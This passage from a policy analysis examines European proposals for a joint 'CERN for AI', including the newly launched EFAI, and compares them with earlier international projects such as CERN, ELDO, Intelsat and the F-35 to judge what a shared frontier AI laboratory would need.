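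The second programme, RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), is closer to what CLAIRE originally wanted. It is a virtual institute that coordinates computing, data, funding and researchers for scientific work without housing them in one laboratory. Breizh-Info's *Intelligence artificielle : l'Europe lance RAISE pour ne pas décrocher en science* (2026) reports that it is starting with 107 million euros and gives a figure of more than 3 billion a year by 2028. The larger figure probably covers all EU research spending on AI, not just RAISE. The Commission promised in 2025 to double that spending to about that level.

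The Commission also set up the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition that offers European developers time on public supercomputers to train a large open model. A competition is cheaper than founding a laboratory and lets officials compare several teams before choosing one. But the winners remain separate companies or consortia, so the competition does not create a lasting institution.

The Centre for Future Generations thinks these efforts could complement one another. The gigafactories would supply the computing, a separate strategy would provide data, and RAISE would coordinate existing researchers. In its view, a laboratory with its own staff was still missing.

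### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched such a laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), on 2 December 2026, according to the French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). EFAI will be a non-profit research laboratory, supported by the European Commission, for projects that are too long-term for private investors and need too much computing for universities.

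EFAI is probably a new version of the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission had planned to launch in the first quarter of 2026. The earlier initiative was also a public-private non-profit, and its backers wanted it to become the best-funded one in the world working on frontier AI. Their stated goal was to develop models that would "push the frontiers of AI".

The goal seems to have changed along with the name. The French announcement puts EFAI's work under the heading "Beyond Large Language Models" and mentions open science, scientific breakthroughs and new European companies. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* still describes EFAI as a joint laboratory for frontier models. If EFAI mainly looks for new methods, it could do useful work with far less computing power than the companies that train the largest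 models, and it would only partly compete with them.

EFAI will start with more than 1 billion euros. Private partners, including AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, have committed 800 million of this over the next five years. That averages 160 million euros a year, slightly more than 1% of what the Centre for Future Generations wanted for its laboratory. AMD is American, and the project is meant to make Europe less dependent on American technology, but Europe has no comparable supplier of AI processors.

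Governments plan to contribute mainly through access to their public computers, which makes most of their share an in-kind contribution. They intend to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI processor, and a year has 8,760 hours, so this equals about 11,400 processors running continuously:

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400

Real processors sometimes stand idle or need repairs. If they did useful work 80% of the time, EFAI would need about 14,300 of them. Either figure is less than 15% of the planned size of one gigafactory.

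The value of this computing depends on which processors the countries provide, because an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one that might be several times faster. If each processor performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly what a good chip from 2023 achieves during training, 11,400 of them would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it finished in 2022, so EFAI could in theory train about seven models of that size a year. That is plenty for testing new ideas but not enough to compete with the largest companies in 2026.

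Even this comparison assumes that EFAI could use all the processors together. A large training run needs thousands of closely connected chips in one place, but the seven countries' supercomputers are spread across Europe and already have other users. If each country offered a small part of its machine, EFAI would have the same total GPU-hours but could train only much smaller models.

The computing may be worth as much as the cash. For example, if EFAI had to rent processors at 2 euros an hour, 100 million hours a year would cost 200 million euros, or 1 billion over five years. As with ITER's components, a country could value its contribution in several ways, so it will be difficult to say how much each has contributed. Paperjam's *IA* reported the day after the launch that the countries still had to settle exactly what each would provide.

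EFAI's founders want to organise it as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that lets three or more EU countries set up a joint body with the Commission's approval, without the long process of ratifying a treaty. The Commission has promised to speed up the approval. The consortium's statutes will have to set out how the members vote, and the founders will have to decide how much influence the private partners get in return for their money.

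EFAI's advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). Telecompaper expects operations to begin in the second quarter of 2027. EFAI is the closest thing yet to a European CERN for AI, but in early December 2026 it still consisted only of commitments and plans.

### Whether any of this deserves the name

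Some of those who popularized the label "CERN for AI" object to how the European Commission has used it. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, published by Science|Business, Hoos and Morten Irgens, another founder of CLAIRE, argue that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what Europe needs. They credit a binding treaty with letting CERN grow from a modest facility into the world's leading particle physics laboratory.

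They are right about the gigafactories, which industry will lead and which have no shared research programme. CERN's accelerators serve outsiders too, but scientists choose the experiments for their scientific value, and the results are public. A company that trains a model at a gigafactory will usually keep it and sell access.

The objection is weaker against EFAI, which is meant to have its own laboratory, a legal body and contributions from several governments. It has no treaty, but other arrangements can also make countries keep their promises, and waiting for a treaty could leave EFAI years behind. The more serious question is whether the governments will commit their computers long enough for researchers to plan.

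Konrad Seifert, a co-founder of the Simon Institute, is more hopeful about Europe than most critics. In *All sounds good except when you look*, he argues that Europe is closer to a CERN for AI than the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh thinks. He blames much of Europe's inaction on an overly cautious culture, which suggests that a few determined people could still get a laboratory started.

### Inspectors instead of a laboratory

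Other critics think governments should set up an inspection agency first. Their model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* urges people to campaign for such an agency instead of a joint laboratory. One reader replied that they had assumed the AI safety community had already moved from the laboratory idea to the agency idea, but the post's author still regularly hears calls for a CERN.

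Inspectors are easy to justify if the main worry is that companies will build something dangerous. A new laboratory would not stop those companies and could add another competitor. Inspectors could limit what everyone builds without recruiting thousands of researchers or catching up with the leading companies.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty requiring audits of models developed with more than a set amount of computing. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's security and how the developer is run. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were too high.

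*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would go further by halting dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs. Because its members would not trust one another, they would track AI chips and check how their owners used them.

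Both plans rely on the fact that training an advanced model takes many specialised chips, which are easier to find than software. But researchers keep discovering ways to get the same performance with less computing. A computing threshold that covers every dangerous model today might not cover an equally dangerous one in a few years, so governments would have to keep lowering it. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban some kinds of research, which inspectors would find much harder to detect than a data centre.

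An inspection agency also has to give countries a reason to join, which Ho and colleagues saw as a difficulty for any body that sets and enforces rules. Under the treaty that the IAEA helps to enforce, countries that give up nuclear weapons get access to peaceful nuclear technology. A joint laboratory could offer a similar bargain by giving countries that accept inspections a share of the AI it develops. Hassabis has suggested combining a CERN-like project to do the research with an IAEA-like body to watch for unsafe projects elsewhere.

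MAGIC would need inspectors in any case, because its members could not otherwise be sure that nobody was secretly breaking the ban. For a project of that kind, the inspection agency would have to be set up before the project or at the same time. Europe's plans, by contrast, are mainly meant to give Europe its own research and technology, which an inspection agency would not provide, even if it made AI safer.

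## Whether physicists cooperated because little was at stake

A common objection to using CERN as the model for a joint AI laboratory is that physicists could share theirs because they had so little to fight over. The argument has four steps:

1. Particle physics yields no weapons and no products.
2. CERN's members therefore lose little when other countries see their results.
3. Frontier AI yields both weapons and products, so countries that shared it could lose a great deal.
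4. CERN's success is therefore no evidence that countries would share frontier AI.

Belfield (2024) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that CERN, ITER and the International Space Station are mainly scientific and lack significant dual-use (civilian and military) implications. Frontier AI, by contrast, is arguably a vital strategic asset. Belfield concludes that a joint project between the United States and China is "neither feasible nor desirable", but thinks one between the United States and its allies is worth exploring.

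The law professor Kevin Frazier is more pessimistic. In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (2024), he calls the link between particle collisions and weapons "attenuated (if not nonexistent)", and adds that CERN's purely scientific mission spared its members quarrels over how to share revenue. He expects governments to hold back data and experts even from a body that only studied AI's risks. Friendly countries have trouble sharing too, since US law keeps Japanese citizens out of sensitive government-sponsored research. Frazier therefore prefers something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews existing research and doesn't need a shared laboratory.

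Others make narrower versions of the argument. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that theft of results is not a problem in fundamental physics but could be critical for advanced AI. The London think tank Chatham House contrasts CERN's pure science with AI companies' commercial secrets and the rivalry between the United States and China, but still considers a CERN for AI a credible option for safety research.

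Even if every step is right, the argument only removes CERN as evidence that a joint AI laboratory would work, without showing that one would fail. Evidence on whether it would fail can come from projects in which countries tried to share something valuable.

### What CERN's members stood to lose

The first step of the argument, that little was at stake, is true of CERN's results. Knowing the mass of the Higgs boson doesn't help anyone build a weapon, and when a country reads about it in a journal, the countries that paid to measure it are no worse off.

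The claim that little was at stake is less accurate for the technology CERN's staff built than for the physics results it produced. Superconducting magnets and particle detectors have medical uses, and some equipment was sensitive enough that the United States refused to let CERN send a laser to the Soviet accelerator at Serpukhov. The World Wide Web was also invented at CERN, which released the software for anyone to use in 1993. The web became enormously valuable, but CERN's members had no reason to fight over it in advance because none of them foresaw it.

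Governments also had strategic reasons to join. Krige argues that the United States wanted CERN partly as a safe way to bring West Germany into European research. Hoos and Irgens write in *The European Commission is playing with words* that the founders wanted sovereignty, and that no European country could on its own rival the United States or the Soviet Union in science. Seifert suggests that the Americans also hoped to slow France's work on nuclear weapons. That claim deserves caution because Seifert half-jokingly calls the account propaganda and describes it as a patchwork of inferences.

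A country can have two kinds of stake in a joint project: what it would lose if others obtained the results, and what it would lose by staying out. CERN's members had almost nothing to lose if others obtained the results, but a country that stayed out risked losing its best physicists and its influence over European science. Those conditions were close to ideal for cooperation, whereas with frontier AI both stakes are high.

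De Broglie and Rabi both expected countries to cooperate more easily where fewer national interests were involved, so CERN's founders seem to have agreed with today's sceptics. That expectation is one reason Rabi wanted no reactor at CERN. The stakes there were low partly because the founders had left out the research that would have raised them.

CERN still works to keep the stakes low. In *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025), the physicist John Ellis describes visiting a foreign research group with one of CERN's directors-general to discuss working together. The talks ended abruptly when the group revealed that it worked on military lasers. CERN turned down another institute after finding that it worked on ballistic missiles. It does work with some institutes that also do military research, but only if a fence separates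 the military researchers from the civilian ones. Ellis believes this strictness helped CERN host teams from adversaries such as India and Pakistan, or Iran and the United States.

An AI laboratory could try to do the same by choosing only the less sensitive research. But it would be much harder to tell which research that is, since a model that helps chemists design medicines might also help someone design a poison. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* notes that a body developing advanced AI jointly would also have to build systems powerful enough to affect international stability while keeping dangerous ones from spreading. CERN has never faced this problem, because a more powerful accelerator does not make its published results more dangerous.

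### Europe's satellites and Europe's rocket

In 1962 Western European governments agreed to set up two space organisations. The European Space Research Organisation (ESRO) would build scientific satellites, and the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) would build a rocket to launch satellites. ESRO was modelled on CERN. Amaldi and Auger, who had done much to set up CERN, also promoted ESRO, and Auger became its first director-general.

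The stakes were much higher at ELDO, because a rocket that can launch a satellite can also carry a warhead. The first stage of its rocket, Europa, was Blue Streak, which Britain had designed as a nuclear missile and then cancelled. France built the second stage and West Germany the third. Italy worked on the test satellite, Belgium and the Netherlands supplied ground and radio equipment, and Australia provided the launch site.

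ESRO put seven satellites into orbit on American rockets between 1968 and 1972, while ELDO never put anything into orbit. The British stage of ELDO's rocket generally worked, but the French stage failed in both 1967 launches that used it, and the German stage failed in 1968 and 1969. In 1970 all three stages fired, but the nose cone did not come off, so the rocket was too heavy to reach orbit. The guidance system of an improved version failed in 1971, and the members abandoned the rocket in 1973.

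European countries shared science successfully but failed to share a technology with military and commercial value, as the sceptics would predict. But ELDO was also badly organised. Each government placed the contracts for its own part of the rocket, and ELDO's staff, like ITER's managers later, had little authority over the manufacturers. That arrangement would probably have caused trouble even if the rocket had no such value. ELDO also lost its largest early supporter when Britain decided in 1968 to stop contributing to new work. Britain pulled out of CERN's next accelerator in the same year, so it was evidently willing to leave a collaboration even without high stakes.

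Europe's next rocket is a useful check. In 1973 the Europeans agreed to build Ariane, with France paying for more than 60% and the French space agency managing the work. It reached orbit on its first launch, in December 1979. Its military and commercial value was at least as great as Europa's, so high stakes alone cannot explain why Europa failed. (Ariane's engineers could also learn from Europa's mistakes, so leadership may not deserve all the credit.)

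### Intelsat

Intelsat, the satellite consortium, is harder for the sceptics to explain, because its members knew from the start that a global communications network would bring a great deal of money and political influence.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the United States chose not to build the Intelsat network alone, though it could have. The Soviet Union was ahead in the space race but behind in communications satellites, so a global network offered the Americans a quick victory. They also wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviets did. The likely alternative was a private monopoly run by AT&T, the American telephone company, which planned to serve mainly rich countries. Imposing a system on other countries would have been poor propaganda, and the United States would have needed their permission for ground stations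 anyway.

In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other countries on a communications satellite network. The Americans negotiated with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia. They avoided the United Nations because they expected the Soviet Union to cause delays there and developing countries to demand one vote per country. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they did not have the technology. The countries signed interim agreements in August 1964, only two years after the American law.

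Votes depended on how much each member was likely to use the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States about 60% of the votes, and other rules kept its share from ever falling below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans needed some support from Europe. To stop the Europeans from blocking everything, the additional share required fell to 8.5% after 60 days for decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites themselves. In the end, members made most decisions unanimously.

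COMSAT managed the system and chose manufacturers by competition. A member's firms could expect work in proportion to its investment only if their price and quality were competitive. A country whose firms won little work still got the satellite service, a financial return on its investment, and free access to the inventions and technical data. Each ELDO member, by contrast, was guaranteed a part of the rocket to build.

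The first satellite went up in April 1965, and the network covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

The other members had accepted American control on the condition that they could renegotiate later, when they expected to be in a stronger position. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979, and set out a procedure for countries that wanted separate systems. The Americans had expected to lose influence, but by then they had already got their way on the early decisions they cared about most, especially what kind of satellite to use.

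Members gradually needed Intelsat less. National satellite systems began to compete with it in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, and in the 1990s it lost telephone traffic to fibre-optic cables. The end of the Cold War also removed much of the American government's original motive, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. The network had done what its founders wanted, but Intelsat held its members together only while it offered them something they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

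Intelsat also excluded the most sensitive uses. Armed forces built their own classified satellites, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from them. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that allies can share a valuable commercial technology, but much weaker evidence that they would share one whose civilian and military versions are the same.

### A shared fighter aircraft

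For a project with military value, Belfield prefers a comparison with the F-35, a fighter aircraft that the United States developed with allies including Britain, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands. The main contractor is the American company Lockheed Martin. The partners fall into three tiers by how much they paid, and those in higher tiers get more access to the technology, better chances to bid for work and earlier delivery.

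The United States paid for most of the F-35's development and kept control of the programme. It declined to give its partners the aircraft's software source code, even though Britain had paid more than any other partner. In 2019 it removed Turkey from the programme for buying a Russian air defence system, although Turkish firms were making hundreds of parts. ITER's members could not have removed Russia in the same way.

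The programme is notorious for delays and overspending, but manufacturers have delivered more than 1,000 aircraft. Allies have therefore shared even a front-line weapon, though the terms let the leading country decide how much to share and with whom.

### Comparing the cases

| Project | Value of the results to others | Leadership | Division of work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Low | Council, one vote per country | Mostly contracts from a shared budget | Still running after 70 years |
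| ESRO | Low | Council, one vote per country | Mostly contracts from a shared budget | Seven satellites in orbit |
| ELDO | High | No dominant member | Each country built its own part | Never reached orbit |
| Ariane | High | France | Contracts roughly in proportion to payments | Reached orbit on first launch |
| Intelsat | High | United States | Competitive contracts | Global network in five years |
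| F-35 | High | United States | Firms bid, with access by tier | Delivered, but late and over budget |

Three of the four projects with valuable results succeeded, so high stakes do not make sharing impossible. Those three each had a dominant member, while ELDO, the one that failed, did not. CERN and ESRO succeeded without a dominant member, but they were not among the four projects with valuable results. This pattern might suggest that countries can share valuable technology only if one of them is in charge.

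That may well be true, but six cases cannot establish it. Unlike Intelsat, ELDO had no leader and guaranteed each country a part, and its members had less experience with the technology. Any of these differences could have made its rocket fail, and we cannot test them separately. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports similar warnings from historians of nuclear policy, who often have to draw lessons from a single case.

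Another plausible explanation is that countries cooperate when they have no domestic alternative. This fits the Europeans in Intelsat, who joined when they could not build their own satellites and drifted away once they could. It also fits France's decision in 1985 to leave the project that became the Eurofighter, since France could build a fighter by itself. But it does not explain the United States, which had an alternative to Intelsat and still chose to share.

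A shared rival explains American behaviour better than low stakes do. Competition with the Soviet Union gave the United States a reason to be generous, and its interest in Intelsat declined after the Cold War. But ELDO's members faced the same Soviet Union and failed to build a working rocket, and the F-35's partners began developing it in the 1990s, when they had no comparable rival.

The table also omits projects that never started. The most important is the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal for an international body to control all dangerous nuclear activities. According to research that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. With the plan included, the record of cooperation looks much better among allies than among rivals.

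The International Space Station is a partial exception. The United States invited Russia to join in 1993, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from working on other countries' missiles. Belfield therefore understates the station's strategic importance. But the two countries did not share their rocket designs, and they were on unusually good terms at the time.

### When high stakes are a reason to pool

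Supporters of a joint laboratory can reply that high stakes give countries more reason to work together. In 2024, Belfield expected training a frontier model to cost 10 to 100 billion dollars within a decade, and the computers to cost about ten times as much, so even the United States might want help paying. Sastry and colleagues add that if every new developer of frontier AI creates large safety and security risks, one joint project could be better than several separate ones. Forethought argues that allies might accept a small share on American terms because even a small share would be worth a lot.

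Suppose a technology is worth 100 billion dollars and costs 30 billion to develop. A leading country has an 80% chance of succeeding alone, a smaller one has a 10% chance, and together they have a 90% chance. The leader can expect to gain 50 billion by going alone (80% of 100 billion, minus the cost), but only 30 billion from a partnership that splits costs and gains equally. The smaller country would lose money on average by going alone, so it would much prefer the partnership.

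Suppose the technology is worth ten times as much and costs the same. The leader expects 770 billion alone and 435 billion from an equal partnership, so it has even more reason to refuse, while the smaller country is more eager to join. They could still make a deal if the leader took about 89% of the costs and benefits. The remaining 11% would be worth roughly 96 billion to the smaller country, compared with 70 billion if it tried alone. This is essentially Forethought's point, and it resembles the bargain at Intelsat, where the leader took most of the votes and the others accepted the best terms they could get.

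The example assumes that the countries can divide the benefits like money. They can divide profits from selling AI services, but a military advantage is worth having only if an opponent lacks it. If the leading country mainly wants superiority over the other, it will not cooperate, however the shares are divided.

It also assumes that the leader keeps its word. To guard against a broken promise, the weaker partner needs something that the leader will still want after the technology works. Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb during the Second World War, when the stakes were very high and they had a common enemy and a written agreement between Churchill and Roosevelt. In 1946, with the war won and the bomb built, Congress passed a law that cut off the exchange of nuclear information, and Britain had to develop its own bomb. Bostrom cites this as an example of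 an American commitment that did not last.

Some of America's allies may have much more bargaining power over AI than they had over communications satellites in 1964. Forethought notes that the United States depends on TSMC in Taiwan to make advanced chips and on ASML in the Netherlands for the machines that make them, whereas it needed no ally's technology to build the satellites. The allies' bargaining power would weaken if the United States built a complete chip industry at home or had already bought enough chips.

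High stakes are much less likely to bring the United States and China together, since each can develop advanced AI without the other and would worry about how the other might use it. Bostrom suggests this could change if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing to build advanced AI carried an extreme risk of catastrophe. Even great powers might then consider slowing down and relying on a shared project, because each would have more to fear from the technology than from its rival.

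## What the record implies for a joint frontier AI laboratory

A joint frontier AI laboratory could work in principle, because allies have shared valuable technology before, usually with one country in charge. Its founders would have to decide how to pay for it, where to put it, what to keep secret and what happens when a member leaves. Earlier collaborations are a good guide to some of these decisions but offer almost no guidance on others.

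### Years from proposal to results

The four main projects all took years to get from a proposal to an agreement, and much longer to produce anything.

| Project | First proposal | Founding agreement | First results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | 1949 | 1953 (after 3.5 years) | First accelerator, 1957 (8 years) |
| Human Genome Project | 1985 | Official start, 1990 (5 years) | Rough draft, 2000 (15 years) |
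| James Webb Space Telescope | 1996 | 2007 (11 years) | First images, 2022 (26 years) |
| ITER | 1985 | 2006 (21 years) | Start of research, planned for 2034 (49 years) |

Some of these dates are debatable. The genome project had no single founding agreement, so the table uses the official start of the American programme. NASA was already developing the Webb telescope when it signed with the Europeans and Canadians, so waiting for the agreement did not hold it up. (Astronomers had also discussed a successor to Hubble at a workshop in 1989, seven years before the concept studies.)

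A laboratory proposed today that moved at CERN's pace would have an agreement in 2030 and its first results in 2034. At ITER's pace, its members would sign in 2047 and begin research in 2075. AI could change a great deal in that time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who estimated a 50% chance that AI would be able to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect this within a decade.

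The AI proposals have moved slowly so far. Marcus called for a CERN for AI in July 2017, and more than nine years later the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) still consists of plans and commitments. CERN had an accelerator running within eight years of de Broglie's message. The comparison is a little unfair, because few politicians were interested in the idea before ChatGPT.

There is strong evidence that large treaty organisations start slowly, but weaker evidence that smaller or looser arrangements do. Intelsat's members signed their first agreements within two years, and EFAI, which does not need a treaty, should start work in the second quarter of 2027. CERN's founders saved time by setting up a cheap provisional body to design the machines while governments were still negotiating, and an AI laboratory could do the same.

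A joint AI laboratory would also have to make later decisions faster than CERN does. Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026) describes a two-year wait for a decision on CERN's next accelerator. That wait is reasonable for a machine that would start up in the 2040s, but if an AI laboratory took two years to approve a training run, its rivals would probably have already replaced the kind of model it was planning.

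### Buying processors instead of building machines

ITER's magnets and Webb's sunshield took so long partly because nobody had made anything like them before. An AI laboratory can buy standard processors. Chatham House thinks AI facilities could grow much faster than earlier scientific megaprojects because they are modular, although processors are in short supply. In 2024 the American company xAI said it had installed 100,000 processors in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days.

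The EU's gigafactories show how much delay can remain. The Commission announced them in February 2025. That December, it planned to invite formal bids in early 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria (2025), but it did not do so until late July. The Good Lobby, a non-profit organisation, expects the Commission to choose the winners in early 2027 and the first sites to open that year at the earliest.

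The EU will therefore have spent about two years deciding who should build the gigafactories and who should pay. Faulty or late hardware cannot explain that time, because nobody had yet won a contract to install any. Funding was also uncertain. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that only about 1 billion of the planned 30 billion euros was committed when bidding opened.

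Standard hardware removes most of the delay that comes from inventing and fitting together unique parts. Webb and ITER provide strong evidence of that delay. Standard hardware does little to shorten the time governments take to agree. The Centre for Future Generations calls late infrastructure a chronic problem in the EU and wants the laboratory to hire people from industry who have already built large AI clusters.

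Processors also age faster than accelerators. CERN's Proton Synchrotron, which started up in 1959, is still one of the injectors for the Large Hadron Collider. Technology companies usually write off their servers after five or six years, and Nvidia, the leading chipmaker, brings out a new generation roughly every year. If the computing a euro buys doubles every two years, a laboratory that fixed its order in 2027 but could not switch the chips on until 2031 would get a quarter as much computing per euro as a rival that ordered in 2031.

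Founders can avoid much of this loss by agreeing on a budget first and choosing the chips as late as possible, or by renting. The Human Genome Project similarly left most of its sequencing until the machines had improved. But an AI laboratory cannot build up equipment over decades as CERN has. If a processor costs 30,000 euros and lasts five years, replacing 100,000 of them on that schedule costs an average of 600 million euros a year, almost half of what CERN's members pay for the whole laboratory.

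### Which countries need to share the cost

CERN's members joined because none of them could afford a competitive accelerator alone. Whether that reasoning applies to AI depends on how large the joint laboratory would be. CERN lists France's contribution for 2026 as 159.7 million Swiss francs, or 12.96% of the total, so all the members' contributions add up to about 1.23 billion francs. The table compares that total with the AI proposals and with the capital spending that three American companies announced at the start of 2026.

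| Organisation | Amount per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EFAI | 160 million euros and 100 million GPU-hours | Private partners' average contribution, and time on public computers |
| CERN | 1.23 billion Swiss francs | Members' contributions |
| Laboratory proposed by the Centre for Future Generations | Almost 12 billion euros | Mainly computing |
| Meta | 115 to 135 billion dollars | Planned capital spending |
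| Alphabet (Google) | 175 to 185 billion dollars | Planned capital spending |
| Amazon | About 200 billion dollars | Planned capital spending |

At that rate Alphabet spends as much in about three days as CERN's members contribute in a year. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the companies' data centres also run search engines, online shops and other firms' software, and much of their AI computing serves customers instead of training new models. But even if only a tenth of Alphabet's spending went into developing models, that tenth would exceed the largest European proposal.

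The United States does not need partners to pay for a frontier laboratory, since its companies already run several. China can also pay for its own. Germany, France, Britain and Japan could each probably afford 12 billion euros for a year or two if they made AI a national priority, but would struggle to keep up as costs rose several-fold. Twelve billion euros is more than 40 times Germany's annual contribution to CERN. Finland or Poland could take part only by sharing the cost.

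EFAI is too small to need several countries' money. Germany pays CERN about 250 million francs a year, more than EFAI's private partners will contribute between them. The Élysée said the initiative would pool resources that no single European country or company could assemble, which may be true of the researchers and data but not of the money. The better reasons for sharing EFAI are that it can recruit from seven countries and that its members avoid paying for seven similar laboratories.

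Money also would not make a European laboratory independent. European leaders want their own AI partly because, as Ursula von der Leyen said in December, "we have seen the United States and China restrict access to advanced technologies" (Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*). Yet the gigafactories will use American chips. Sastry and colleagues point out that governments can deny people processors much more easily than algorithms or data, because processors are physical goods and only a few firms can make them. Staff at Serpukhov could find a substitute for an American laser, but a European laboratory that lost access to American processors would have nothing comparable to buy.

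### Cash or computing time

CERN and ITER provide fairly strong evidence that a laboratory should collect cash and let its managers spend it. CERN could turn down expensive bids for the LHC's magnets, while ITER had to wait for members to repair or deliver their parts. Cash also makes a missing contribution easier to absorb. In 2026 the CERN Council excused Ukraine from that year's contribution and raised the member states' contributions in proportion to their shares, but ITER's other members could not have replaced Russia's magnet that way.

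CERN accepts some payment in kind. When Slovenia became a full member in 2025, it paid a special contribution of 4.1 million francs, partly in cash and partly in goods or services (Brouwer, 2026, *Annual Progress Report status for 2025*). Payment in kind causes little trouble when the amounts are small and the laboratory can do without any one item.

Computing time is a much safer contribution to accept than a magnet. If one of EFAI's seven members withheld its share, the laboratory would lose about a seventh of its computing and could rent more. But an hour on a slow chip counts for as many GPU-hours as an hour on a fast one, so members have a reason to offer their oldest machines. EFAI could prevent this by counting the calculations performed instead of the hours. It could also require members to provide time in long, uninterrupted blocks.

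The number of sites matters too, because EFAI's members could train their largest models only by linking their computers over long distances. The Centre for Future Generations wanted about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" on no more than five campuses, joined by very fast connections. The gigafactory rules are looser. A single gigafactory can spread over several sites and even several countries, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. This would let more governments claim one but could make the largest training runs harder.

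### The Human Brain Project

Europe has already tried to run an ambitious computing project across more than 100 universities and institutes. In 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project as one of two scientific "flagships", each with a planned budget of up to 1 billion euros over ten years. The project's leader, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, wanted to simulate an entire human brain on a supercomputer.

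Within a year of the project's start, in July 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter to the Commission threatening to boycott the project. Many thought that simulating a whole brain was premature because nobody knew enough about how brains work. They also objected that the leaders had too much control and had dropped cognitive neuroscience (the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour) from the core of the next phase.

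A mediation committee largely agreed with the critics in 2015. The project's board dissolved the three-person executive committee that Markram led, and the project brought back cognitive neuroscience and focused more on tools for other researchers. It ended in 2023, having cost about 600 million euros, of which the EU paid about 400 million. It produced detailed maps of the brain, computers modelled on nerve cells, and a shared research platform called EBRAINS, but it never simulated a whole human brain.

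Spreading the work across Europe was only part of the Human Brain Project's problem. Its groups did not have to fit their work together, and many did not believe in the main goal. The Human Genome Project was also scattered, but each centre could read its own stretch of DNA, and the funders moved most of the work to five centres when they needed to go faster. ATLAS has well over 100 institutes, but their equipment must all fit into one detector.

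AI researchers also disagree about methods, especially about what might come after large language models, the question EFAI plans to study. The brain project is better evidence that a government should not commit a flagship project to one scientist's contested idea than it is against scattered laboratories in general. On that broader question it is weak evidence, because it is only one case. EFAI could avoid depending on a single idea by funding competing approaches and letting outside reviewers decide which to expand.

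### Keeping the models secret

CERN has to publish its results, and this openness helps keep the collaboration together. Physicists can check one another's work, small members have access to the same results as large ones, and young researchers can build careers on their papers. A laboratory that produced dangerous AI models could not be this open.

A trained model consists of numbers called weights. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would fit on a one-terabyte portable drive. Someone who copied the weights could run the model without the laboratory's permission, remove its safety training and share it. The laboratory would therefore have to keep the weights secret even from many of its own staff.

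Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025), in *A Joint International AI Lab*, look to Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous viruses, as a model. These laboratories show that scientists can do useful research under strict physical controls. However, national authorities run most of them, and biologists usually publish what they learn even though the viruses stay contained. An AI laboratory might have to keep some findings secret as well, because a better training method would help anyone trying to build a similar model.

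Secrecy also makes it harder for members to trust the laboratory. In the Human Genome Project, everyone could see each night what the other centres had released. In a closed AI laboratory, a small member would have to take the managers' word for what a model could do and who was using it. One remedy is to let each member send its own inspectors. Sastry and colleagues discuss another, multiparty control, in which a risky training run can go ahead only if several parties approve it. This would stop the host from acting alone, but any party whose approval was needed could delay the work, much as ITER's members can.

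Recruitment may suffer most. CERN can attract particle physicists without matching commercial salaries because it has the only machine of its kind. The best AI researchers can already use excellent machines at companies that pay far more. Chatham House worries that a public body without access to the most capable systems would be less attractive. A closed laboratory also could not offer researchers the freedom to publish. The Manhattan Project recruited many leading physicists to secret work, but it did so during a world war.

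The Centre for Future Generations suggests hiring well-known scientists who will attract others, as the British and American AI safety institutes did with Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano. It also proposes different levels of access, so that most researchers could work openly with outsiders while a smaller group did the sensitive work. The F-35 partnership used tiers successfully, although the lower tiers had to accept American control. None of the big-science projects had to protect a product that someone could copy in minutes, so there is little evidence on how to protect one.

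### Rivals and departing members

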